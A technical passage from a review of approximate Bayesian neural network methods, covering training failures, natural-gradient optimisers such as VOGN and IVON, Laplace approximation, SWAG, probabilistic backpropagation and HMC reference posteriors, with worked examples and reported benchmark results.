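A noisy loss curve and slow progress are normal with one draw per step. Valdenegro-Toro warns that training takes several times as many epochs as for a point network. The clearest sign of failure is a loss that goes to infinity or becomes NaN (not a number). He writes that this tends to happen with large models trained with Bayes by Backprop, and that Flipout does not always prevent it.

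Other failures are less obvious, but logging the expected log-likelihood and the KL term separately makes them easier to spot. If the KL term drops towards zero while the loss of a ten-class network stays near 2.30 nats per example, the weights have gone back to the prior and the network predicts no better than chance. If the standard deviations barely change during training, the data have had little effect on them, and the network's uncertainty mostly reflects their initial values.

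Training can also get stuck when the noise in the weights is large relative to their means, because the gradients become too noisy. Kingma and colleagues found this problem and capped each weight's variance at the square of its mean.

The usual remedies are to start with smaller standard deviations, take the means from a trained network with point weights, increase the KL weight gradually, and draw more weight samples per step. Another is to put Gaussians on fewer layers. The simplest version, with Gaussians only on the output layer, is faster and more stable, but Valdenegro-Toro considers the resulting uncertainty poorer.

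Few people now write the updates by hand. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, list four PyTorch libraries that implement variational Bayesian networks: their own Torch-Uncertainty, Lightning-UQ-Box, BLiTZ and Bayesian-Torch. BLiTZ is mainly for adding Gaussian layers to existing PyTorch models with little extra code. Torch-Uncertainty also covers ensembles and other approaches, which makes comparisons easier. It can save the best version of a network for each validation measure, because the epoch with the lowest error is often not the one with the best calibration. Pyro and TensorFlow Probability are more general tools for probabilistic models, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* used Pyro to train its classifiers.

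## Fitting with curvature: natural-gradient methods

Bayes by Backprop becomes very slow as networks grow. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, tried it on three image classifiers and could train only the smallest. After 800 passes through the data, that network was 3 percentage points less accurate than the same network trained with Adam for 210 passes. Their alternative uses the curvature of the loss to set both the size of each step and the variance of each weight.

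### The natural gradient

A plain gradient step limits how far the parameters move in Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of how much a distribution changes. Khan and Nielsen (2018), in *Fast yet Simple Natural-Gradient Descent for Variational Inference in Complex Models*, illustrate this with two pairs of Gaussians. The parameters are equally far apart in both pairs, but the Gaussians in one pair barely overlap, while those in the other are almost identical.

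Suppose a step moves the mean of a weight by 0.1. If the weight's standard deviation is 1, the KL divergence between the old and new Gaussians is 0.005 nats, which is negligible. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the divergence is 50 nats, and the two Gaussians barely overlap. A learning rate small enough for the narrow Gaussian therefore hardly moves the wide one.

The natural gradient corrects for this. It is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix,

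F = E_q[∇ log q(w) ∇ log q(w)ᵀ]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters of q. F measures how fast the distribution changes as its parameters change. For the mean of a single Gaussian it is 1/σ², so the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient times σ², and narrow Gaussians automatically take smaller steps.

For millions of weights, inverting F looks hopeless, but for Gaussians a program never has to compute it. One can describe a Gaussian by its "natural" parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), or by the averages of w and w². Khan and Nielsen show that the natural gradient for the first description equals the ordinary gradient for the second. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam*, worked this out for a diagonal Gaussian with prior N(0, s²). With step size β, each weight's update is

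1/σ² ← (1 − β)/σ² + β(N·H + 1/s²)

μ ← μ − βσ²(N·G + μ/s²)

N is the number of training examples. G and H are the first and second derivatives of the average loss per example, averaged over weights drawn from q. The second line uses the new σ². The mean's update resembles Newton's method, which divides a function's slope by its curvature to step towards the minimum.

In the one-weight model y = wx, starting again from μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, N·H is 20 and N·G is −11. One step with β = 1 gives a precision of 20 + 1 = 21 and a mean of 0.5 + 10.5/21 = 1, which is the exact posterior. The Bayes by Backprop step worked through earlier moved the mean only to 0.584 and the standard deviation to 0.1017. This comparison favors the natural gradient because a linear model's loss is exactly quadratic and the step used exact averages, while a real network needs many small, noisy steps.

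### Curvature sets the variance

The precision stops changing when 1/σ² = N·H + 1/s². In the notation of the later methods this is

σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

Here h is a running estimate of the curvature H for that weight, and λ is the effective sample size, normally N. (Sørensen and colleagues used λ for the strength of regularisation, which here is δ.) The weight decay δ corresponds to a prior with standard deviation 1/√(λδ).

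For example, if a network is trained on 50,000 images with δ = 0.0002, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.32. A sharp weight with curvature h = 1 gets σ = 0.0045, and a flat one with h = 0.001 gets σ = 0.13. Moving the sharp weight by 0.1 would add about 250 nats to the training loss. Moving the flat one as far would add only a quarter of a nat, so the data barely constrain its value. A weight with no curvature keeps the prior's standard deviation.

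### VOGN and per-example gradients

At many points, the loss of a neural network has negative curvature in some directions. A few negative curvature estimates can make the precision negative, which is impossible for a Gaussian. Khan and colleagues avoided this in Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN) by replacing the curvature with the average of the squared gradients of the individual examples in a minibatch, which is never negative. The approximation improves as the network fits the data better, though some error remains because the algorithm evaluates the gradients at sampled weights.

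The order of squaring and averaging matters. If two examples have gradients of +2 and −2, the average of their squares is 4 but the square of their average is 0. Adam uses the square of the average, because backpropagation delivers a minibatch's gradient already summed. Khan and colleagues proved that, for a minibatch of M out of N examples, the expected value of this quantity is

u·(average squared gradient) + (1 − u)·(full gradient)², with u = (N − M)/(M(N − 1))

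With M = 128 and N = 50,000, u is 0.0078. Near the end of training the full gradient is close to zero, so the estimate is about 128 times too small. Where the prior contributes little, the standard deviations are about 11 times too large.

Experiments agreed with the theorem. On logistic regression, where another method can find the best diagonal Gaussian, VOGN with one example per minibatch came close to it. Vadam, a variant that squares the minibatch gradient as Adam does, was further off but improved as the minibatches shrank. On a credit dataset of 690 examples, VOGN trained a small network quickly at every minibatch size from 1 to 128, whereas plain gradient steps converged slowly and noisily. Good convergence did not guarantee good predictions, however, and in a comparison on small regression datasets, dropout with sampling at test time outperformed both Vadam and plain gradient steps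 overall.

Osawa and colleagues scaled VOGN to ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used momentum, batch normalisation and learning-rate schedules from ordinary training, and first tuned a version without weight sampling. VOGN trained an 18-layer network to 67.4% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for Adam and 67.8% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in the same number of epochs. Computing a gradient for every example made VOGN two to five times slower than Adam in most of their runs.

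Two of their adjustments changed the posterior they were fitting, and both tend to reduce its variances. They added a damping constant to h, which stops the noise and the steps from getting too large but also narrows the Gaussians. They also multiplied N by 5 or 10 to account for random crops and mirror images of the training photographs. Those copies are not independent observations, so this treats the data as stronger evidence than they are.

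### IVON, one step at a time

Improved Variational Online Newton, or IVON, gets its curvature estimate from the ordinary minibatch gradient. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, built it from an earlier method by Lin, Schmidt and Khan. For every weight, one step goes as follows:

1. Draw ε from N(0, 1) and set w = μ + σε.
2. Run the minibatch with these weights and backpropagate to get ĝ, the gradient of the average loss.
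3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ · (w − μ)/σ².
4. Update the running average of the gradient, g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ, and divide it by 1 − β₁ᵗ at step t to get ḡ, which corrects for starting at zero.
5. Update the curvature, h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
6. Update the mean, μ ← μ − α(ḡ + δμ)/(h + δ), with learning rate α.
7. Update the standard deviation, σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The estimate in line 3 works because curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. If the loss curves upwards, shifting the weight up raises the gradient and shifting it down lowers it, so the gradient and the shift are positively correlated. On average over the draws, ĥ exactly equals the average curvature, even for ReLU networks, whose loss does not have a second derivative everywhere.

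A single draw gives a very noisy estimate of the curvature, however. In the one-weight model at μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the true curvature of the average loss is 10. A draw of ε = 1 gives ĝ = −4.5 and ĥ = −45, and a draw of ε = −1 gives ĝ = −6.5 and ĥ = 65. The two values of ĥ average to 10, but each is off by 55.

The last term in line 5 keeps the precision positive despite such negative values of ĥ. With x = (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h)/(h + δ), the update multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2. This factor is never below one half, so the precision cannot fall by more than half in one step. In the example, σ = 0.1 corresponds to h = 49.5, with λ = 2 and δ = 0.5. If β₂ were 0.4, a plain running average with ĥ = −45 would give h = −7.2 and no valid variance. The extra term raises h to 25. With β₂ = 0.9 and α = 1, the full step moves h to 40.9, μ to 0.60 and σ to 0.110.

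Adam has no counterpart to lines 1, 3 and 7. It evaluates the gradient at the weights themselves, keeps a running average of ĝ² instead of h, and divides by the square root of that average, where IVON divides by h + δ. Otherwise Adam and IVON are nearly the same, and they each store three numbers per weight. Bayes by Backprop with Adam stores six, because the mean and ρ each need two running averages.

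Shen and colleagues compared the curvature estimates on a 20-layer image classifier. Squaring the minibatch gradient gave 88.8% accuracy, and squaring each example's gradient, as VOGN does, gave 92.4%. IVON's estimate gave 92.6% and used little more than half of VOGN's memory.

### Choosing the settings

IVON's learning rate can start at the value that works for SGD in image networks, but for transformers it needs to be higher than Adam's, around 0.1 to 0.3. The four settings below need more care.

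Shen and colleagues recommend setting the **effective sample size, λ**, to the number of training examples, which gives the ordinary ELBO. If λ is too small, the weights become so noisy that training is unstable. If it is too large, the Gaussians shrink until every draw gives almost the same network, and averaging predictions over draws gives nearly the same result as using the means alone. Shen and colleagues make an exception for fine-tuning on very small datasets, where a larger λ stabilised the short training runs.

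**Initial curvature, h₀.** Together with λ, this sets the noise at the start. Values between 0.01 and 1 usually work. Shen and colleagues varied it for the 20-layer classifier, trained on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. The starting σ below follows from their λ and δ:

| h₀ | Starting σ | Test accuracy | Test loss per image (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 9.9% | 2.30 |
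| 0.002 | 0.095 | 44% | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 92.7% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 92.3% | 0.26 |

At h₀ = 0.001 the network learned nothing, and its loss matched random guessing among ten classes. At 0.002 the accuracy varied greatly between runs. Starting with a Gaussian that is too narrow does much less harm than starting with one that is too wide.

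The averaging rate β₂ has to be very close to one because each ĥ is so noisy. Shen and colleagues mostly used 0.99999, compared with Adam's usual 0.999, and report that 0.999 or even 0.9999 can make training unstable. With β₂ this high, the starting value of h fades slowly. After the 200,000 steps of the CIFAR-10 runs, h still includes about 13.5% of its starting value. With h₀ = 0.5, a weight whose true curvature is zero would therefore end with σ of about 0.017, although the formula gives the prior's 0.32. The final uncertainty of flat weights thus partly reflects the initial setting, as it can in short runs of Bayes by Backprop. Shen and colleagues advise watching the values of h during training.

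Clipping each entry of (ḡ + δμ)/(h + δ) to ±0.001 stabilises training in transformers. At a learning rate of 0.15, this limits each weight's movement to 0.00015 per step. A tighter limit usually needs a higher learning rate.

### Language models from scratch

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language-model design, on 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, with one draw of the weights per step. They compared IVON with AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Validation perplexity was:

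| Weights | AdamW | IVON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

IVON beats AdamW by about 0.03 nats per token at 773 million weights. The gap is small but consistent across the three sizes, and averaging over more than eight draws of the weights improved the result further. The comparison was not quite even, because the AdamW settings came from earlier published work and the IVON settings from a grid search on a smaller model. It is safer to conclude that a diagonal Gaussian can now be trained at this scale without losing accuracy than that IVON is the better optimiser. No earlier variational method had trained language models of this size from scratch.

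Shen and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 440-million-weight language model. IVON beat their own AdamW runs on six of eight language tasks, but the model's developers had published AdamW scores that equal or exceed IVON's on all eight. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce those scores.

IVON also works badly with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sum using its mean and variance over the minibatch. Many standard image networks use batch normalisation, so switching an existing design to IVON may require changing the network as well as the optimiser. Shen and colleagues used a 50-layer network with a different kind of normalisation for their ImageNet runs. VOGN had trained well with batch normalisation, and they leave the reason for the difference to future research.

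The IVON experiments also weaken the case against plain gradients. On a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 272,000 weights, Bayes by Backprop reached 91.1% accuracy when it started from the same variances as IVON, compared with 91.9% for SGD and 92.7% for IVON. Good starting variances are apparently enough to make Bayes by Backprop usable at this size, though the researchers found it hard to apply to larger problems.

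### Fine-tuning and other uses since 2024

Much of the later work puts the Gaussians on only a small part of a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of commonsense questions. Average accuracy was 76.1% with AdamW and 78.9% with the means that IVON learned. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 21.8 percentage points with AdamW and 17.2 with the IVON means. Averaging predictions over ten draws of the weights reduced the calibration error to 10.6 points but lowered accuracy to 77.8%.

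On one of the six sets, a collection of hard science questions, sampling lowered accuracy substantially, from 69.9% to 66.3%, slightly below AdamW. Multiplying the variances by a factor between 0 and 1 at test time gives intermediate results, so a user can trade accuracy against calibration without retraining. Cong and colleagues point out that the change to the large matrix is not Gaussian, since it is a product of two Gaussian matrices. They recommend the smallest λ that still trains stably and a starting variance close to the final one. Most of them had also worked on IVON.

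In an outside test, *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (Chen, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni, a 3-billion-weight model that accepts sound as well as text. The questions concerned whale and dolphin calls, the order of sounds in a recording, and everyday scenes. Over ten runs, accuracy was within half a point of AdamW's, but average calibration error fell from 16.2 points with AdamW to 11.7 with the means alone and 10.0 with eight draws. When the model could decline to answer and had to keep its error rate below 5%, it could answer 59% of the questions instead of 47%. With four draws or fewer, accuracy could be worse than with the means.

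Most of the calibration gain in that experiment came from training with noisy weights, not from averaging predictions. The settings help explain why. Chen used λ = 10 million for about 8,100 training questions, so the variances are those of a posterior in which each question is counted about 1,200 times. Weight decay was zero, which corresponds to an infinitely wide prior. The resulting Gaussians are useful but far from the Bayesian posterior that the ELBO describes.

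IVON has been harder to adapt to differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model, usually by clipping each example's gradient and adding Gaussian noise to the sum. IVON's curvature estimate multiplies the gradient by (w − μ)/σ², which is typically about 100 in magnitude when σ = 0.01, so it amplifies the privacy noise by the same factor. *DP-IVON-GRADSQ* (Jamoussi, Dridi et al., 2026) returns to estimating curvature from the squared minibatch gradient, subtracts the known variance of the privacy noise and sets negative results to zero.

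On CIFAR-10, their method was competitive with private versions of SGD and Adam under weak to moderate privacy, but its accuracy and calibration worsened faster under strong privacy. They suspect that late in training the subtraction leaves zeros for many weights, so h only decays and no longer reflects curvature. Larger minibatches helped by diluting the noise.

IVON also did worse than ordinary training in one experiment on very small transformers. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained six-layer models to infer a hidden modular-arithmetic rule of the form z = ax + by from examples in the input. They compared IVON with a last-layer Laplace approximation, which trains the network normally and then fits a Gaussian to only its final layer. On the hardest test, with new rules and new inputs, the conventionally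 trained networks generalised across a wider range of training conditions, and IVON was competitive only when the training set included most of the possible inputs. With both methods, epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply in the conditions where the models began to generalise to new rules, so IVON's uncertainty was informative even though its accuracy was lower.

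## Variances without variational training, and sampling as the reference

When a network already works, retraining it with IVON often takes too much computation or effort. The Laplace approximation estimates the variances from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, and SWAG estimates them from how much the weights vary late in training. Probabilistic backpropagation replaces ordinary training, but it updates the Gaussians by formula, without sampling weights. None of these methods measures how far its result is from the exact posterior. To measure that, researchers need samples from the posterior itself, which take an enormous amount of computation for all but the smallest networks.

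### The diagonal Laplace approximation

Training with weight decay finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. Close to that peak the log of the posterior is roughly a downward parabola, and the log of a Gaussian is exactly a downward parabola. The Laplace approximation therefore puts a Gaussian at the trained weights and matches its width to the curvature there. In the diagonal version, with prior N(0, s²), the variance of weight i is

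σᵢ² = 1/(Hᵢ + 1/s²)

Hᵢ is the second derivative, with respect to weight i, of the training loss summed over all examples. IVON's variances converge to the same formula as Laplace's, but IVON averages the curvature over draws around the mean, while Laplace uses the curvature at a single point. If the exact posterior were Gaussian, the two methods would give the same variances, which would be too small for correlated weights.

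In the one-weight model y = wx, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and prior precision 1, training ends at w = 1, where the curvature is 20. The Laplace variance is 1/(20 + 1) = 1/21, which equals the exact posterior variance because the model is linear.

The curvature of a real network can be negative, so programs usually substitute the generalised Gauss-Newton approximation. For a network with one output f, it is

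Hᵢ ≈ Σₙ Λₙ (∂f(xₙ)/∂wᵢ)²

where Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output: one over the noise variance in regression, and p(1 − p) in two-class classification. It is never negative, and in the one-weight model it gives 20 again.

Sampling weights from this Gaussian often gives very poor predictions. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) trained an image classifier that was 80.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. Averaging its predictions over draws from its Laplace posterior cut the accuracy to 21.7%. This happened even though their Gaussian kept correlations within each layer, which a diagonal Gaussian ignores. It used KFAC, which writes each layer's curvature as a product of two smaller matrices.

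If a ReLU unit is inactive on every training example, small changes to its weights do not affect the training outputs. The curvature of the training loss with respect to those weights is therefore zero, and they keep the full width of the prior. A random draw of the weights can then switch the unit on and feed noise into the rest of the network, an effect that the curvature at the trained weights does not reflect.

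The usual remedy is to predict with a linearised network, which replaces f by its tangent at the trained weights w*:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*) ∂f(x)/∂wᵢ

The inactive unit has zero derivatives, so its noise disappears. Immer and colleagues argue that the Gaussian should be used with the linearised network's predictions, because the Gauss-Newton formula is that network's exact curvature and the Gaussian therefore describes its weights. With the same Gaussian, the linearised classifier was 81.4% accurate. Linearising also removes the need for sampling in regression, because the output is Gaussian with mean f(x, w*) and, for a diagonal Gaussian, variance Σᵢ σᵢ² (∂f(x)/∂wᵢ)².

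Diagonal Laplace is much weaker than the versions with correlations. On eight small classification datasets, Immer and colleagues' linearised diagonal Laplace never had a lower test NLL than the point network. Its NLL was lower than that of a diagonal Gaussian trained with Bayes by Backprop on four datasets, equal on one and higher on three. On the digits dataset, the NLL was 0.094 for the point network, 0.219 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.409 for diagonal Laplace. Refitting the diagonal Gaussian variationally inside the linearised model reduced the 0.409 to 0.149, so much of the gap to the point network came from how the variances were set, not from the diagonal shape.

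Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) compared many variants of the Laplace approximation on image data in *Laplace Redux*. They advise against the diagonal variant, which did significantly worse than KFAC. Their PyTorch library defaults to a KFAC Gaussian over the last layer only. Fixing the other layers' weights usually improved predictions by reducing underfitting. It also makes the linearisation exact, because the output is a linear function of the last layer's weights. *laplax* (2025) provides Laplace approximations for JAX.

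The prior's variance still needs tuning after training. One can choose it using validation data or the Laplace estimate of the evidence p(D), which needs no held-out examples. For the one-weight model, the Laplace estimate of log p(D) is −2.60, which equals the exact value.

The Laplace approximation is the sensible choice when a network is already trained and nobody wants to train it further. I would use a diagonal covariance over all the weights only if a larger covariance did not fit in memory.

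### SWAG

SWAG needs some further training but no second derivatives. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and keep running SGD at a high constant learning rate, so that the weights wander around a good region instead of settling. At the end of each epoch the program updates two running averages for every weight, one of w and one of w². The diagonal version then sets

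μ = average of w, σ² = average of w² − μ²

If a weight's recorded values are 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the mean is 1.0 and the average square is 1.032. The variance is therefore 1.032 − 1.0² = 0.032, and the standard deviation is 0.18. In the experiments on small photographs, the program recorded values from epoch 160 to epoch 300.

The spread of the weights during SGD depends on the learning rate, so it need not match the spread of the posterior. When SGD trains the one-weight model on the average loss per example, using one of the two observations at random for each step, the weight fluctuates around the correct mean of 1. Its long-run standard deviation is 0.011 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 0.063 at 0.1, while the exact posterior standard deviation is 0.218. A learning rate of 0.139 would match this, but at 0.144 the fluctuations grow without limit.

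In large networks, the path of SGD stays within a small part of weight space, so Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most other directions. They also found that the diagonal version had almost no variance along the main directions in which the weights of a 164-layer classifier moved, since those movements involve many weights changing together.

Full SWAG adds correlations by storing how the last K snapshots differed from the running mean. Its Gaussian matched the shape of the posterior well in the main directions of those differences. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a single SWAG run on the 164-layer network had a test NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three point networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. Diagonal SWAG also did well on test likelihood, but was generally less well calibrated than full SWAG.

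SWAG makes sense when there is enough compute for more epochs of the usual training and the code should stay nearly unchanged. Networks with batch normalisation need an extra pass over some training data for every draw of the weights, to recompute the normalisation statistics.

### Probabilistic backpropagation

Probabilistic backpropagation sends a mean and a variance through the network in place of a single number. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, designed it for regression with ReLU units. The mean and variance of each unit's sum come from the same three-term formula that Hinton and van Camp used, scaled by the number of inputs. If the sum is treated as Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the unit's output has mean

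m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. A similar formula gives the variance. The method then pretends that the unit's output is Gaussian as well and moves on to the next layer. For a sum distributed as N(0, 0.1²), half the true outputs are exactly zero, and the method replaces them all with a Gaussian of mean 0.040 and standard deviation 0.058.

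At the end of the network this gives Z, the probability of the observed answer averaged over the weights. Backpropagation supplies the derivatives of log Z, and each weight's mean m and variance v change to

m ← m + v · ∂log Z/∂m

v ← v − v² [(∂log Z/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Z/∂v]

These are the mean and variance of the distribution that Bayes' rule would give for that weight after one more example, as long as Z is correct. The update needs no separate learning rate because the variance v serves as one.

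In the one-weight model, the weight starts at its prior, with mean m = 0 and variance v = 1. The first observation is y = 1.25 at x = 1, and the prediction for it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The derivatives of log Z are 1 with respect to m and 0.1 with respect to v, so the new mean is 1 and the new variance is 1 − (1 − 0.2) = 0.2. The second observation, y = 2 at x = 2, equals the model's predicted mean, so the mean of the weight stays at 1 and its variance falls to 1/21, about 0.048. The final mean and variance match those of the Laplace approximation and the exact posterior.

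Each time the program goes through the data again, it treats every example as new and adds another 20 to the precision, so after 40 passes the standard deviation would be 0.035, about a sixth of the right value. Hernández-Lobato and Adams acknowledge that too many passes make the variances too small, though they used 40 in their experiments. Removing an example's earlier contribution before adding it again would fix this, but the program would have to store a separate set of contributions for every example.

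"Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks" reports tests of networks with one hidden layer on ten regression datasets. Probabilistic backpropagation had lower error than ordinary training on six. Its test likelihood was clearly better than that of Graves's variational method on eight and practically tied on the other two. On the smallest dataset, 308 measurements of yachts, probabilistic backpropagation took 12 seconds and the variational method took 954. Most of that gap comes from tuning, since the variational method ran 30 times to find its settings and probabilistic backpropagation ran once.

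An active learning experiment gives more evidence about the variances. Starting from 20 labelled examples, each method chose nine more, each time taking the one it was least certain about. On the yacht data, choosing examples this way instead of at random reduced the final error from 5.4 to 4.1 for probabilistic backpropagation, from 4.6 to 3.2 for sampling from the exact posterior, and from 15.9 to 15.5 for a diagonal Laplace approximation. The variances from probabilistic backpropagation were therefore good enough to pick useful examples, although the network had only ten hidden units. The diagonal Laplace method failed because it could not set the prior and noise levels properly. Probabilistic backpropagation is a reasonable choice for a small regression problem with little time for tuning. It is harder to recommend for large classifiers, which the 2015 version did not cover.

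### Drawing samples from the exact posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, is the method Neal applied to networks in 1992. It needs only f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) and its gradient, both of which a program can compute, because the unknown log p(D) cancels. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum m from N(0, 1) for every weight.
2. Move the momentum half a step along the gradient, m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w).
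3. Move the weights, w ← w + Δm.
4. Move the momentum another half step, using the gradient at the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times to reach a proposal w′ with momentum m′.
6. Accept w′ with probability min{1, exp(f(w′) − f(w) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖²)}. Otherwise stay at w and count it again as a sample.

The moves imitate a particle sliding over a surface that is lower where the weights are more probable. In the one-weight model, starting from w = 0.5 with momentum 1 and Δ = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.65, then 0.88, then 1.13, passing the most probable value and ending far from where it started. Exact simulation would keep f(w) − ½‖m‖² constant, so every proposal would be accepted. Finite steps introduce small errors, and step 6 corrects for them exactly.

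HMC does not assume a shape for the posterior. Its samples can follow a skewed or curved region, or one with several peaks, and their distribution approaches the exact posterior as the run gets longer, which is why HMC is used as the reference. However, every small step needs the gradient over the entire training set.

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, is the cheap version. It takes an ordinary minibatch gradient step and adds noise of a carefully chosen size:

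w ← w + (a/2) ĝ + √a · ζ

Here ĝ is the minibatch estimate of ∇f(w), scaled up to the whole dataset, ζ is a fresh draw from N(0, 1) for each weight, and a is the step size. SGLD leaves out the acceptance test, so it is correct only in the limit of tiny steps. In the one-weight model with exact gradients, a = 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 0.224, close to the true 0.218, but a = 0.1 gives 0.317. Minibatch noise adds a second error. Very small steps reduce both errors, but the weights then move slowly.

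### What the reference posterior looks like

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on realistic networks. These were a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used neither batch normalisation nor randomly altered copies of the training images, to keep the posterior well defined.

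Each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 steps of size 0.00001. The trajectory length was set to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, which comes to 0.70 for a prior variance of 1/5. This length would be ideal if the posterior were as wide as the prior, and for most individual weights the measured posterior width was close to the prior's. One sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The full run had three independent chains, each of which kept 240 samples after discarding the first 50, and used more computation than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The point network used for comparison trained for 500 epochs.

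Even this does not guarantee the exact posterior. The researchers compared variation between chains with variation within them, and the chains looked interchangeable for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Some individual weights differed strongly from chain to chain, so the samples are a good reference for predictions but a poorer one for the weights. A slice through the posterior containing three samples from one chain showed what looked like three separate peaks, which a single Gaussian could not represent.

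They then measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced HMC's predictions on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method predicts the same class as HMC. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
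| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGLD with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Plain SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, fitted variationally | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Point network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The diagonal Gaussian agreed with HMC more than the point network did, but less than every other method. It closed about 38% of the gap between the point network's 85.5% agreement and the 94.0% that HMC reached with itself, while the ensemble closed 71%. The ensemble's result was a surprise because ensembles are usually described as non-Bayesian, though the ensemble also used about 30 times as much training. The diagonal Gaussian was fitted with Adam, starting from a trained network, and a natural-gradient method such as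 IVON might have done better.

Agreement with HMC does not guarantee good calibration. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the diagonal Gaussian and the deep ensemble were better calibrated than HMC, which was underconfident. HMC also did badly on corrupted images, where even a single network with point-estimate weights could beat it.

The experiments also cast some doubt on how much the prior matters. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. The mixture's large gain in Blundell and colleagues' digit experiment may therefore be due more to the diagonal Gaussian's limits than to the mixture describing the weights better. But the networks and tasks are different, and the two components of Izmailov and colleagues' mixture were much closer in width, with the narrow one half as wide as the other.

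Izmailov and colleagues also tested cold posteriors, which raise the whole posterior to the power 1/T with T below 1 and so sharpen it. Others had reported that Bayesian networks need this to beat ordinary training. With HMC on the film reviews, the ordinary posterior at T = 1 had the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures tried, and colder ones improved only the ECE, slightly. Izmailov and colleagues then reran the earlier experiments and traced most of the cold posterior effect to randomly altered copies of the training images. The effect vanished without those copies, although that has not settled the debate.

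### A competition scored against HMC

The same samples were the reference for a public contest at NeurIPS 2021. Entrants had to match HMC's predictions, so accuracy alone was not enough to win. According to the organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), the light track used CIFAR-10, and the extended track added medical images and regression problems with gaps in the data.

A team that included Thomas Möllenhoff, Yuesong Shen and Emtiyaz Khan won the first prize with an early version of IVON. Their group's announcement, Team ApproxBayes' *Neurips* (2021), reports that they won both tracks.

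*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the competition organisers' report, notes that every winning entry used an approximation with several peaks, so their success is not evidence for a single diagonal Gaussian. A mixture of diagonal Gaussians, each trained from a different start, combines the spread within each peak with the variety between peaks that makes deep ensembles effective. It requires as many training runs as there are peaks.

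### Sampling since 2025

Sampling from the exact posterior has not become routine. In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat the 2021 HMC runs as the gold standard. They rate sampling as more faithful than variational fitting, but computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings. They consider last-layer methods the most practical form of Laplace approximation.

Some recent work draws samples from a Gaussian with full correlations without storing the covariance matrix. The program starts with a random change to all the weights. It then works through the training data in batches, repeatedly removing the part of the change that would alter the linearised network's outputs. The remaining change is in a direction that the training data do not constrain at all, and these are the directions that matter for epistemic uncertainty. A diagonal Gaussian cannot represent most of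 them, because they involve many weights changing together. However, the samples ignore uncertainty in the directions that the data constrain only weakly.

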